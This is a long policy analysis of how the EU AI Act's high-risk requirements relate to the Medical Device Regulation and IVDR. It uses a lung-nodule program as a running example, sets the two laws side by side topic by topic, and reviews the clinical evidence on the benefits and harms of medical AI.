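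Hogan Lovells expects the Commission to use its powers to bring back significant parts of the AI Act's requirements, through Annex I and common specifications. Stephen Gilbert, the professor of regulatory science, was more cautious. He told Medical Device Network that he welcomed the idea of including the AI requirements in the MDR, but with the "major caveat" that it was unclear when or whether this would happen. He expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits.

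Other industries already work this way. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account under the laws on vehicles, railways and other listed products. The omnibus applied a similar model to machinery. According to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*, it exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act and empowered the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI by delegated act. That power is specific to AI, whereas the power in the device reform covers new risks and technologies in general.

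The MDR's history gives some reason to worry about delays. The regulation required the Commission to adopt common specifications for certain products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers, by 26 May 2021. The Commission adopted them in December 2022, about 18 months late. For AI requirements for devices, the Commission would have no deadline.

Under Section A, by contrast, the Commission can use delegated acts to limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall (recital 5 of the omnibus). This could remove some of the duplication that manufacturers complain about without moving the device laws to Section B.

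The two sections therefore differ most if the Commission does nothing. In that case, the nodule program would have to meet Articles 8 to 15 in full from 2 August 2028 under Section A, but none of them under Section B.

### The nodule program under each section

The table assumes that the program stays in class IIb and that its maker first sells it after 2 August 2028.

| | Section A | Section B, before a Commission act on AI | Section B, after such an act |
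|---|---|---|---|
| Does a notified body take part? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a high-risk AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does the notified body check? | The MDR and the AI Act's high-risk requirements | The MDR | The MDR, with any AI requirements the Commission has added |
| Must the maker examine its data for bias? | Yes, under Article 10 of the AI Act | Only as far as the MDR's general duties require it | Depends on the act |
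| Must the program keep automatic logs? | Yes, under Article 12 of the AI Act | No specific AI Act duty | Depends on the act |
| Does the hospital have duties as a deployer? | Yes, under the AI Act | No | No, unless lawmakers add them separately |
| Can the maker use an AI Act sandbox? | Yes | No | Yes, as far as the MDR has integrated the high-risk requirements |

Even before a Commission act, the manufacturer of a Section B device would still need clinical evidence, a risk management system and a certificate, and would still have to report serious incidents. How far those duties already cover bias or declining performance is a separate question. The device reform would also create sandboxes under the MDR, so the manufacturer could test its program under supervision without using the AI Act's sandboxes.

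The outcomes in the column for Section B after an act could vary widely, depending on what the Commission adopted. If it copied Articles 9 to 15 into Annex I, manufacturers would be in nearly the same position as under Section A, but with the rules in one law instead of two. If it adopted only a short common specification on documentation, few of the requirements in those articles would apply again.

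### A high-risk label without the duties

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a briefing of 24 March 2026, argued against relying on later acts. Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, who research law and technology regulation, wrote it to oppose amendments that would have moved devices to Section B through the AI omnibus rather than the device reform, but most of their argument applies to both.

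The doctors and hospitals argued that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful high-risk obligations. Proponents of the amendments planned to "mirror" the AI Act's requirements in the device laws. The doctors and hospitals replied that safeguards would then depend on delegated acts and standards, with "no guarantee as to their timing or scope". They also doubted that the change would simplify anything, because each product law would need its own AI rules and these could diverge.

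The "high-risk" label would keep some legal use, since it would determine the devices for which the Commission's later acts had to consider the high-risk requirements. But a hospital that saw "high-risk AI system" in a product's documents could easily assume that a notified body had checked the product's data and human oversight against the AI Act.

The briefing is less convincing on urgency. It says that safeguards must apply immediately, and that keeping devices under the AI Act would ensure that they applied "from the outset". But the high-risk duties for devices were still more than a year away. If equivalent rules from the Commission took effect by then, the move to Section B would not delay protection for patients. Section A does not guarantee timely protection either, because lawmakers could postpone the duties again. They would have to pass a new law to do so, whereas under Section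 B the Commission could cause a delay simply by not acting.

Manufacturers denied that the move would weaken the rules. Parliament had backed a move to Section B in its negotiating position on the omnibus, and MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued that Parliament had chosen neither to delete nor to weaken the high-risk requirements for medical devices. A move to Section B leaves the text of those requirements intact, but unless the same law also writes them into the device laws, they stop being binding on devices until the Commission acts.

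The Commission had made its case in the device reform, three months before the briefing. It raised concerns about overlaps, and argued that it could add specific AI requirements where needed and that the proposal's tools pursue the same objectives as existing EU policy on AI. The last two points answer the claim that the Commission wants no AI rules for devices, but not the objection about timing and scope. A deadline, or the delay that the German doctors asked for, would answer that objection better.

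The Commission also offered little analysis of what the move would mean for patients. It decided the reform needed no impact assessment and instead published a staff paper with an estimate of cost savings. It reported that stakeholders supported greater consistency with EU legislation on AI, but 260 of the 427 submissions to its call for evidence came from companies and business associations, and one came from a consumer organisation. Stakeholders could also support consistency without supporting Section B, since CPME and HOPE believe the present arrangement is consistent.

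### Lower risk classes for software

Another part of the device reform could exempt some software from the high-risk requirements even if the device laws stayed in Section A. The European Commission's summary of the proposal lists software among the products that would move to lower risk classes under the MDR.

A program reclassified from class IIb to class IIa would still need a notified body, so it would remain high-risk. A program reclassified from class IIa to ordinary class I would not need one, so it would stop being high-risk unless Annex III covered it. Deleting Article 4 of the proposal, as CPME asked, would not prevent this.

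The nodule program is unlikely to drop to class I, because a missed cancer can do serious harm. Programs whose errors have mild and reversible effects, such as an app that grades acne, are more likely to. The summary lists no similar reduction under the IVDR, so software that looks for tumours in images of biopsied tissue would keep its class.

TMF (2026), a German platform for medical research networks, and its partner organisations asked for a version of Rule 11 that gives more weight to the context in which software is used and how people use it. Under such a rule, the nodule program might be in a lower class if it gave a second opinion after a radiologist had read the scan than if it decided which scans radiologists could skip. The class would then match the real risk more closely. But a hospital short of radiologists might start to rely on the program for the first reading, and the manufacturer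 could not fully prevent this.

Software that kept its class would also face lighter checks. For class IIa devices and non-implantable class IIb devices, the notified body would examine the technical documentation of only one representative device in each category or group. It would examine more during later surveillance only if data from the market raised concerns. If the maker of the nodule program also sold a similar program for liver scans, the notified body might examine the liver program's documentation and never examine the nodule program's. Certificates would normally have no expiry date, and the notified body would carry out unannounced audits only when there was cause for one.

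This would weaken Section A as well, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on 3 December 2026 that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from these checks, but the concern is reasonable. Under the Commission's proposal, notified bodies would examine fewer AI products in detail and check fewer AI-specific requirements in those they did examine.

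## Do the medical device laws already cover the risks of AI?

The MDR and IVDR already cover most of the risks that CPME and HOPE listed in the March letter, but mainly through general duties that do not mention AI. For example, a manufacturer must deal with a biased model if the bias could harm patients. It does not have to build in automatic logs, and the laws' general requirements do not oblige it to consider rights such as non-discrimination for their own sake.

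CPME and HOPE took their claim from joint question-and-answer guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board endorsed in June 2025. MDCG (2025) states that the device laws address the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". All member states have representatives in both groups, so the statement carries more weight than a lobby group's opinion, but it is not legally binding and does not represent the Commission's official position.

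Flora Giorgio reportedly said, more bluntly, that the MDR does not cover human oversight, data integrity or bias. Giorgio has headed the Commission's medical devices unit since July 2024, according to Luxinnovation's speaker profile, *Flora Giorgio*. The remark is second-hand, so the guidance is better evidence. It would also be too strong if taken literally, because the MDR's general duties cover bias that makes a device unsafe.

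### Seven topics compared

The table compares the AI Act's high-risk requirements with the closest provisions of the MDR. The IVDR has similar provisions, often numbered differently. "By implication" means that a general duty covers the risk without mentioning it specifically.

| Topic | AI Act | Nearest MDR provision | Does the MDR cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and bias | Article 10 | Safety and risk management (Annex I, sections 1 and 3), clinical evaluation (Article 61) | By implication |
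| Human oversight | Article 14 | Risk control and use errors (Annex I, sections 4 and 5) | By implication, and only in part |
| Automatic logs | Article 12 | Monitoring after sale (Article 83) | No |
| Information for users | Article 13 | Instructions for use (Annex I, section 23) | Expressly for purpose, performance and risks, but not for making outputs interpretable |
| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Accuracy and software reliability (Annex I, sections 15 and 17), clinical evaluation | Expressly, though without naming failures specific to AI |
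| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Information security (Annex I, section 17) | Expressly in general, by implication for attacks specific to AI |
| Fundamental rights | Article 9 | None in Annex I | No, unless the problem also affects health or safety |

### Training data and bias

Developers use training data to fit a model, validation data to tune it, and testing data to check the finished system independently. Article 10 of the AI Act applies its rules on representative data to all three. It also requires providers to look for biases, including those that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

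The MDR mainly regulates the finished device. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a device to be safe and effective, with risks that are acceptable when weighed against its benefits. The manufacturer must support this with clinical data that represent the device's intended use.

Suppose the developers of the lung nodule program trained it mostly on scans of men, and it misses more nodules in women. The program would be unsafe for some of the patients it is meant for, which would be a problem for the manufacturer under the MDR. But the MDR relies on the clinical evaluation to reveal this, and the manufacturer might not notice if the clinical data also included few women. Article 10 of the AI Act adds an earlier check, since the provider has to examine the training data as well as the program's results.

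MDCG reads more into the device laws than their wording contains. In a passage on the MDR and IVDR, it says that the data collected, including training data, should sufficiently represent patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. The MDR has no such list for training data. Manufacturers can therefore cite this guidance, which CPME and HOPE also cite, as evidence that regulators already expect representative data under the device laws.

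The device laws and the AI Act still differ on data. Chakraborty and Setty, who both work in industry, conclude in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* that the MDR does not prescribe in detail how manufacturers should govern data for algorithms. The AI Act also lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The device laws give no such permission, so without the Act a manufacturer would need another basis in data protection law.

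### Human oversight

Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* states, "As of today, there is no human oversight requirement in the MDR." That is correct if it means an express requirement, but other MDR requirements are relevant to oversight. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account users' knowledge and training. They must also control risks in a fixed order: first through safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, and last warnings and other safety information.

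The MDCG accepts that human oversight can be part of this process. If the risk analysis for an infusion pump shows that its algorithm could give a dangerous dose, the MDR alone may require the manufacturer to add a stop button.

Article 14 of the AI Act, however, requires oversight measures for every high-risk system, and the provider must decide which ones suit it. The MDR requires them only if the manufacturer's risk analysis calls for them. The maker of the nodule program could argue that radiologists already know how to check a scan and that a line in the instructions is enough. Under Article 14, it would have to design the program so that radiologists can understand its limits, disregard its marks, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

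More human control is not always safer. MDCG warns that the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene during a critical part of the operation if this would put the patient at risk. The right level of oversight therefore depends on the procedure, which supports the manufacturers' view that AI risks need to be assessed in their clinical context. But Article 14 already ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so this is not an argument for removing it.

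### Automatic logs

Logging is the clearest gap in the device laws. The MDR's traceability rules require each device to carry a unique identifier so that authorities and hospitals can follow it through the supply chain, while Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs of what the system does once it is in use.

Article 83 of the MDR requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance after sale, but they can do this through complaints, studies and registries, without the device recording anything. If a patient later learned that the nodule program had missed a tumour, the MDR would not guarantee that anyone could reconstruct how the program had functioned at the time. A log under Article 12 of the AI Act would make this easier, though the article does not specify exactly what a medical device must record.

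MDCG also expects logs to help manufacturers find bias that pre-sale tests did not reveal or that appeared only after the system changed.

CPME and HOPE could have emphasized logging more. Their list of risks that the device laws do not explicitly address omits it, and the March letter mentions it only near the end.

### Information for users

Under the MDR's detailed rules, instructions for use must cover the device's purpose, intended patients, performance, remaining risks and any training that users need. Much of Article 13 of the AI Act overlaps with these rules.

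Article 13 goes further because it also regulates the system's design. A deployer must be able to interpret the output, so a well-written manual may not be enough. If the nodule program gave a suspicious spot a score of 0.7, the radiologist would need to know whether the score was a probability of cancer or only ranked the spot against others.

The difference is smaller for training data. CPME and HOPE wrote that the AI Act requires manufacturers to be transparent about the data behind their products. They do have to describe the data in their technical files, but hospitals do not normally see those files. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include relevant information on the datasets, and on performance in specific groups of patients, only "when appropriate". A hospital might therefore still have to ask how well the program works for women.

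### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The device laws are strongest on accuracy. Annex I of the MDR requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and software to perform reliably and repeatably. The manufacturer must also show in the clinical evaluation that the device performs as claimed and benefits patients.

The MDR is more demanding than the AI Act on whether a device benefits patients, because the Act has no equivalent of the MDR's clinical evaluation. MDCG notes that the Act instead requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. Such a test could show that the nodule program finds 95% of the nodules in a set of scans, but not that patients benefit from the extra findings, some of which lead to unnecessary biopsies.

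The MDR also covers declining performance, one of the risks that CPME and HOPE named. A model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners whose images differ from those in the training data. Article 83 requires the manufacturer to monitor performance throughout the device's lifetime and act on what it finds, whether the cause of a decline is a worn part or an outdated model.

The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. The AI Act names attacks specific to AI, such as "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the training data to make the model produce wrong results. The MDR's general duty probably covers these attacks too, because a manufacturer that ignored a known one would struggle to show that its security was state of the art.

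The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, but it would not fill any gap left by the medical device laws. MDCG points out that medical devices are outside its scope.

### Fundamental rights

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Annex I of the MDR addresses health and safety. These risks often overlap. For example, a program that misses more tumours in one ethnic group is both discriminatory and unsafe. But a psychiatric device could be accurate and medically safe and still intrude on a patient's privacy by revealing their sexual orientation from the way they speak.

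Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, describes fundamental rights as an additional focus of the AI Act in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It expects that manufacturers will have to adapt their risk assessments, and asks for guidance on how to do so. Notified bodies have long judged whether devices could injure people, but they have much less experience assessing respect for human dignity.

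Other EU laws protect these rights too. Data protection law would apply to the psychiatric device with or without the AI Act. The Act also requires the manufacturer to consider such problems before sale, in an assessment that involves a notified body.

### What notified bodies already ask about AI

Notified bodies have assessed AI under the device laws for years, and they have published many of the questions they ask. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a 28-page questionnaire that Team-NB adopted with IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies. It covers a device's whole life, from its developers' skills to its withdrawal from the market. The editors based it on the MDR and IVDR and deliberately left the AI Act's specific requirements for a later revision, so it is a good guide to what the device laws can already support.

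The questions cover most of the March letter's concerns. Notified bodies ask whether the manufacturer has considered bias in the model, unbalanced datasets and differences between groups of patients. They ask how it will detect a decline in performance and protect the model against attacks designed for AI. They also ask whether it has tested if users "blindly trust the product or check the results".

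For each question, the editors list the laws and standards that support it. These references reveal how firm the legal basis is:

- The questions on bias as a risk cite the general safety duties in Annex I of the MDR.
- None of the 16 questions on collecting data cites the MDR or IVDR. They rely on technical standards and, in one case, EU data protection law.
- Five of the eight questions on labelling data, meaning how people mark the correct answers for the model to learn from, cite nothing at all. The other three cite a guide on managing the risks of machine learning.
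- No question asks about automatic logs, or about a way for users to override or stop the system.

A notified body can therefore ask who labelled the scans used to train the nodule program, and whether those people were competent. If the manufacturer refused to answer, the notified body could argue that the MDR requires software development to follow the state of the art, but it would have to defend that interpretation. Under the AI Act, it could instead cite Article 10, which lists labelling among the practices that providers must manage.

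Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, said in its 2025 paper that the device laws' requirements for AI were already "at a considerably high level", but that the AI Act brings "substantial requirements". It named human oversight, logging, fundamental rights and the notified bodies' own access to datasets. Its members earn money from assessments and might benefit from having more to assess. Even so, Team-NB expected administrative problems, such as slow designation by member states, to be harder than the new requirements.

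#### Does practice differ between notified bodies?

Some evidence supports the worry of CPME and HOPE that notified bodies would otherwise take different approaches. The questionnaire is not mandatory, and Team-NB and IG-NB describe certifying AI as a case-by-case decision. MedTech Europe conceded in April 2026 that not all notified bodies have the specialist skills to assess AI.

This evidence shows that notified bodies have room to differ, but not that two of them have reached different decisions on the same product. The questionnaire is also evidence against such differences, since notified bodies wrote it to give manufacturers common guidance, as MDCG had requested in 2022.

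The AI Act would narrow the differences but not remove them, since terms such as "appropriate" accuracy leave room for judgement. CPME and HOPE are right that the Act spells out what to examine, but not every product would receive a full check. MDCG confirms that the device laws' sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI.

### The manufacturers' answer

Manufacturers reply that the device laws are technology-neutral. DigitalEurope (2026) argued in a June position paper that the MDR and IVDR apply to all medical software, "irrespective of whether it uses traditional algorithms or AI/ML techniques".

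The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is technology-neutral, so AI medical devices would still be regulated without the AI Act. The MDR can also cover new technologies without amendment. It dates from 2017, before hospitals used large language models, but its duty to reduce risks applies to devices that use them.

But the present rules can be neutral without being specific enough. A duty to make a device safe leaves open whether the manufacturer must keep logs or examine its training data. The manufacturer has to take any measure the AI Act names, but if the MDR only implies a measure, the manufacturer and the notified body can disagree about whether the device needs it.

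MedTech Europe argues that the device laws already require manufacturers to address risks specific to their technology, and that detailed AI requirements belong in Annex I. It supports "developing" requirements there that reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. These would include the duties of deployers in Section 3, which the Commission's proposal does not mention.

By asking for new requirements in Annex I, MedTech Europe in effect accepts that the annex does not contain them yet. It argues that the device laws can include the AI Act's requirements, while CPME and HOPE claim that they don't yet do so. Both claims can be true, so the disagreement is about whether to write the requirements into the device laws before or after removing devices from Section A.

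Clinical validity is the most important thing to know about AI software that detects cancer in pathology images, but a study demonstrating it would not give the pathologist a log to consult after an error, or show how the software performed in patients the study left out. MedTech Europe argues that, for such software, a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful safety check because the company must already demonstrate clinical validity, but the AI Act does not require a separate assessment.

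### Are language models constantly trained?

The March letter's main example, the language model, combines retraining with prompting, and the two raise different problems under the device laws.

Retraining is hardest to assess when a device keeps learning from patients while hospitals are using it. A "locked" model changes only when the manufacturer releases a controlled update. Team-NB and IG-NB report that manufacturers have struggled to prove that self-learning devices comply with the law. Notified bodies do not currently consider these devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the limits of the original validation.

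Notified bodies therefore already refuse to certify medical devices that constantly retrain themselves without such limits under the device laws. This is a problem for the March letter, because the existing system already handles its most alarming example strictly.

Prompting is a better example. Even a locked language model can give two different answers to the same question, because it usually selects its words partly at random. A small change in the question's wording can also change the answer. The MDR addresses this in principle. It requires software to be designed for repeatability, and notified bodies ask how the manufacturer keeps outputs within the range it has validated. That range is easy to define for a blood sugar reading, but hard to define for a written summary of a patient's history, which could leave out an allergy or invent a diagnosis.

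The AI Act does not solve this problem either, because Article 15 contains no test for generated text. Human oversight under Article 14 is more useful, but only if the doctor has time to check the summary against the record. That check can catch an error that no validation study anticipated.

A locked device can also change through its suppliers and sources. If a manufacturer builds its product on another company's language model and that company updates the model, the product's answers may suddenly change. The same can happen if the product retrieves medical guidelines from a database and someone edits them. Notified bodies ask manufacturers to control outsourced work, keep the model under version control and justify any pretrained model they use. On that basis, a notified body could insist on a fixed version, but neither the MDR nor the AI Act has a rule specifically for this situation.

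### How the laws treat changes after certification

Most AI devices change through manufacturer updates. Both laws can require a new check when a device is updated, but they define the trigger differently.

Under the MDR, a manufacturer needs the notified body's approval to change an approved device in a way that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. This rule, in section 4.10 of Annex IX, applies to devices whose technical documentation the notified body has certified individually, such as those in class III. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the manufacturer must instead report plans for substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices it covers. The notified body then decides whether it needs to do further checks.

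Under the AI Act, a change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment.

Notified bodies and regulators do not quite agree on how the two tests relate. Team-NB suggests that "substantial modification" can be understood as equivalent to "significant change", the term used with the device laws. It adds that those laws do not formally define the term, which has caused disputes. MDCG calls substantial modification an autonomous concept of the AI Act and expects to assess how it applies to devices once the Commission has issued guidelines. Until then, the same update could in theory require a new assessment under one law but not the other.

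#### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act has a special rule for systems that continue to learn. The provider can describe future changes in its technical documentation and have the notified body assess them at the start. Changes within that plan are not substantial modifications, so they do not need a new conformity assessment.

For example, the manufacturer of the nodule program might plan to let it learn from new scans, but only from hospitals that use approved scanners. After each round of learning, the program would have to find at least 95% of the nodules in a fixed set of test scans. If it found fewer, the manufacturer would return to the previous version. The notified body would approve the method and its limits once, instead of reviewing every new version.

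The MDR currently has no express rule of this kind. MDCG nevertheless concludes that a change planned under the AI Act should not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 of the MDR either. This generous interpretation benefits manufacturers, but it depends on the AI Act. If the Act's rules on conformity assessment no longer applied to devices, there would be little reason to read the MDR this way.

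On this point, the Act makes innovation easier than the current MDR does. Lawmakers could put a similar rule in the device laws, since that rule doesn't depend on the other high-risk requirements. MDCG expected future EU guidance to draw on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which in 2025 was preparing its own guidance on planned changes.

The planned-change rule also qualifies the March letter's contrast between adaptive AI and ordinary devices. Both laws allow a device to adapt but require the manufacturer to keep the changes within limits it can justify. Only the AI Act sets out how a notified body can approve those limits in advance.

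### Does the AI Act address agents?

CPME and HOPE named AI agents as one of the future risks. Unlike the nodule program, an agent carries out several steps towards a goal. It might read the program's report, retrieve the patient's earlier scans, decide that a biopsy is necessary and book one.

CPME and HOPE's claim that the device laws do not address communication between machines is too broad. Under section 14 of Annex I of the MDR, devices intended to work together must do so safely and reliably, and manufacturers must reduce risks from the interaction between software and its IT environment. Notified bodies already ask what happens if one AI model corrupts the results of another.

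The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no specific rules for agents in medical devices. Its general definition of an AI system covers them, so an agent that is a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body has to meet the same high-risk requirements as any other such system. The Act therefore covers agents implicitly, which is the kind of coverage CPME and HOPE consider inadequate in the MDR.

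Some of the Act's general rules suit agents better than the device laws do. The Act requires providers to monitor, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. MDCG describes this as the major change the Act makes to monitoring after sale. MDCG also explains that human oversight should include built-in limits that the system cannot override. For instance, the manufacturer could prevent the agent from booking a biopsy until a doctor approves the decision.

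Article 14 is harder to apply when an agent takes many steps without stopping. A radiologist can compare one mark with one scan, but may not notice that an agent retrieved the wrong patient's history six steps earlier. Automatic logs would help find the mistake afterwards. To prevent it, the manufacturer would have to decide which steps a person must approve, and neither law specifies how to choose them.

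## How strong is the evidence that these risks affect patients?

Studies suggest that medical AI can harm patients, but few of them measured harm directly. In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong advice from software, and American researchers have found widely used models that missed most cases of sepsis or put Black patients at a disadvantage. The largest and best-designed trials, however, found benefits. In the March letter, CPME and HOPE cited no clinical studies to support their concerns.

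*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, October 2026) reviewed trials and experiments on how doctors perform with AI. It concluded that large trials support the benefits, while the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies. Trial design may partly explain this imbalance, because trials usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect a harm. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not try to include every relevant one.

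### How many certified products have published evidence?

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 173 CE-marked AI products for radiology listed in a public register in March 2023. They found at least one study for 66% of the products. This is a clear improvement on an earlier count by van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, who found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 products.

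Most of the published studies measure how accurate the software is by itself. Only 31% of the 173 products had a study of anything beyond that, such as whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the software, whether treatment changed, or whether patients lived longer.

The research has other weaknesses. Of the 421 papers that Antonissen and colleagues added to the earlier count, only 45% were independent of the vendor, 16% followed patients forward in time, and about 10% used data from more than one country.

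A product without a published study may still have been tested. The MDR requires clinical evidence before certification, but manufacturers don't have to publish it, so a notified body may have seen data that is unavailable to hospitals. These figures therefore support CPME and HOPE's call for openness better than they support the idea that nobody has checked the products. They are also more than three years old, and several large trials have appeared since.

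Other researchers reached a similar conclusion in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), which examined 14 class IIb imaging products on the European market, including software for lung nodules, and criticised their lack of transparency.

The European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC) and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM) published *AI in European Healthcare*, a joint report written by 22 scientists, on 30 September 2026. The two bodies ask policymakers to treat AI like any other measure in healthcare, which means that someone must prove its benefits, understand its risks and keep monitoring its performance. The first of the ten recommendations EASAC lists is a mandatory, transparent evaluation of each system's net benefit before and after deployment, covering clinical outcomes, safety, equity, quality of life and cost-effectiveness.

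Neither the AI Act nor the MDR requires all of this. The academies also want the AI Act's provisions "integrated" with the MDR and other laws, wording that fits Section A and Section B equally well. The report is not entirely independent of the doctors' campaign, because Christian Lovis, CPME's rapporteur on AI, belonged to the working group.

The group's co-chair, the radiologist Luis Martí-Bonmatí, called the report "deliberately balanced" in Europa Press' *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026). He said everyone in the group agreed that high-risk health AI needs strict human oversight. The most controversial question was how to balance regulation and innovation, since overly rigid rules slow down tools with real clinical value.

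### What do patients gain from diagnostic AI?

The best evidence of such value comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a study of Germany's programme, notes that many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently and are short of radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to one of two groups. In one group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. The analysis covered 105,934 women, making the trial larger than any of the studies of harm described below.

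In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

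Gommers and colleagues concluded that hospitals could consider using the method. The Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the study, so it did not rely on money from a manufacturer.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), argued that the benefit was probably real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. This inference is reasonable, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The panel also cited two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

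Results for colonoscopy are more mixed. The software marks possible polyps while the doctor examines the bowel. Researchers usually measure how often the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with AI. Danish researchers found a similar rise, from 46.6% to 59.1%, among 795 patients in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025).

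The Danish team used a product called GI Genius, and the improvement was statistically significant only among experienced doctors. A Norwegian team found the opposite with the same product. Its paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), reported that inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before, while experienced doctors did not improve. The two teams counted different things, and the Norwegians left out patients from the national screening programme, in whom doctors find more growths. Still, the contrast suggests that a hospital can't judge from a certificate or a single good trial how much a device will help its own patients.

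AI can also save time. Sánchez describes a trial at four comprehensive stroke centres of software that detected blocked arteries on CT scans and alerted the team. Among 243 treated patients, the software shortened the wait for clot removal by about 11 minutes, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

The evidence is different for open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out what is wrong from a patient's whole history. In one randomised trial, 50 doctors solved written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the trial is more informative about how doctors use advice than about what AI can now do.

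Delaying AI devices would keep these benefits from patients. If the MASAI result held elsewhere, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year without AI would detect about 140 fewer cancers in that round. But Transpara reached the market under the existing device laws, and the AI Act lets manufacturers keep selling older models until they significantly change the design. The argument about delay therefore applies mainly to new products and major updates.

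Regulation may already have slowed the arrival of new products. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new CE-marked radiology products in 2020 but only four in 2022. They suggest that the likely causes were the MDR's stricter requirements and a crowded market that had become less attractive to investors, but their data cannot show how much each contributed.

### Does accuracy differ between patients, hospitals and versions?

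The best-known case of bias comes from the United States, where Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial program that selected patients for extra care, using the records of 49,618 people at one academic hospital. The program predicted future health costs and treated them as a measure of illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. When the researchers simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

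The program predicted costs accurately, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and doctors who used the program could not see this flaw. The case is strong evidence that such bias occurs, but weaker evidence that it affects diagnostic devices in Europe, where health systems and patient populations differ.

MASAI provides some evidence in the other direction. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours, which made it a likely place for the software to fail. But the trial tested one product in one country's screening programme. According to Europa Press, Martí-Bonmatí warned that models trained on limited data can give results biased by sex, age or country if nobody validates them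 in other populations. Few published studies of radiology products use data from several countries, so a hospital often can't check for this bias itself.

Better data might help. The European Science-Media Hub's *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026) describes Cancer Image Europe, an EU-funded network where companies can train and validate their products on more than 60 million images from over 150,000 patients.

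The Epic Sepsis Model is the clearest example of a model performing worse than expected in a new setting. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had not noticed because they saw individual alerts and couldn't see how the model performed across all patients.

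That failure supports the case for independent checks and continuous monitoring, but it isn't evidence that the same model would have passed EU certification. The researchers also didn't record how many patients were treated too late because of a missed alert, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

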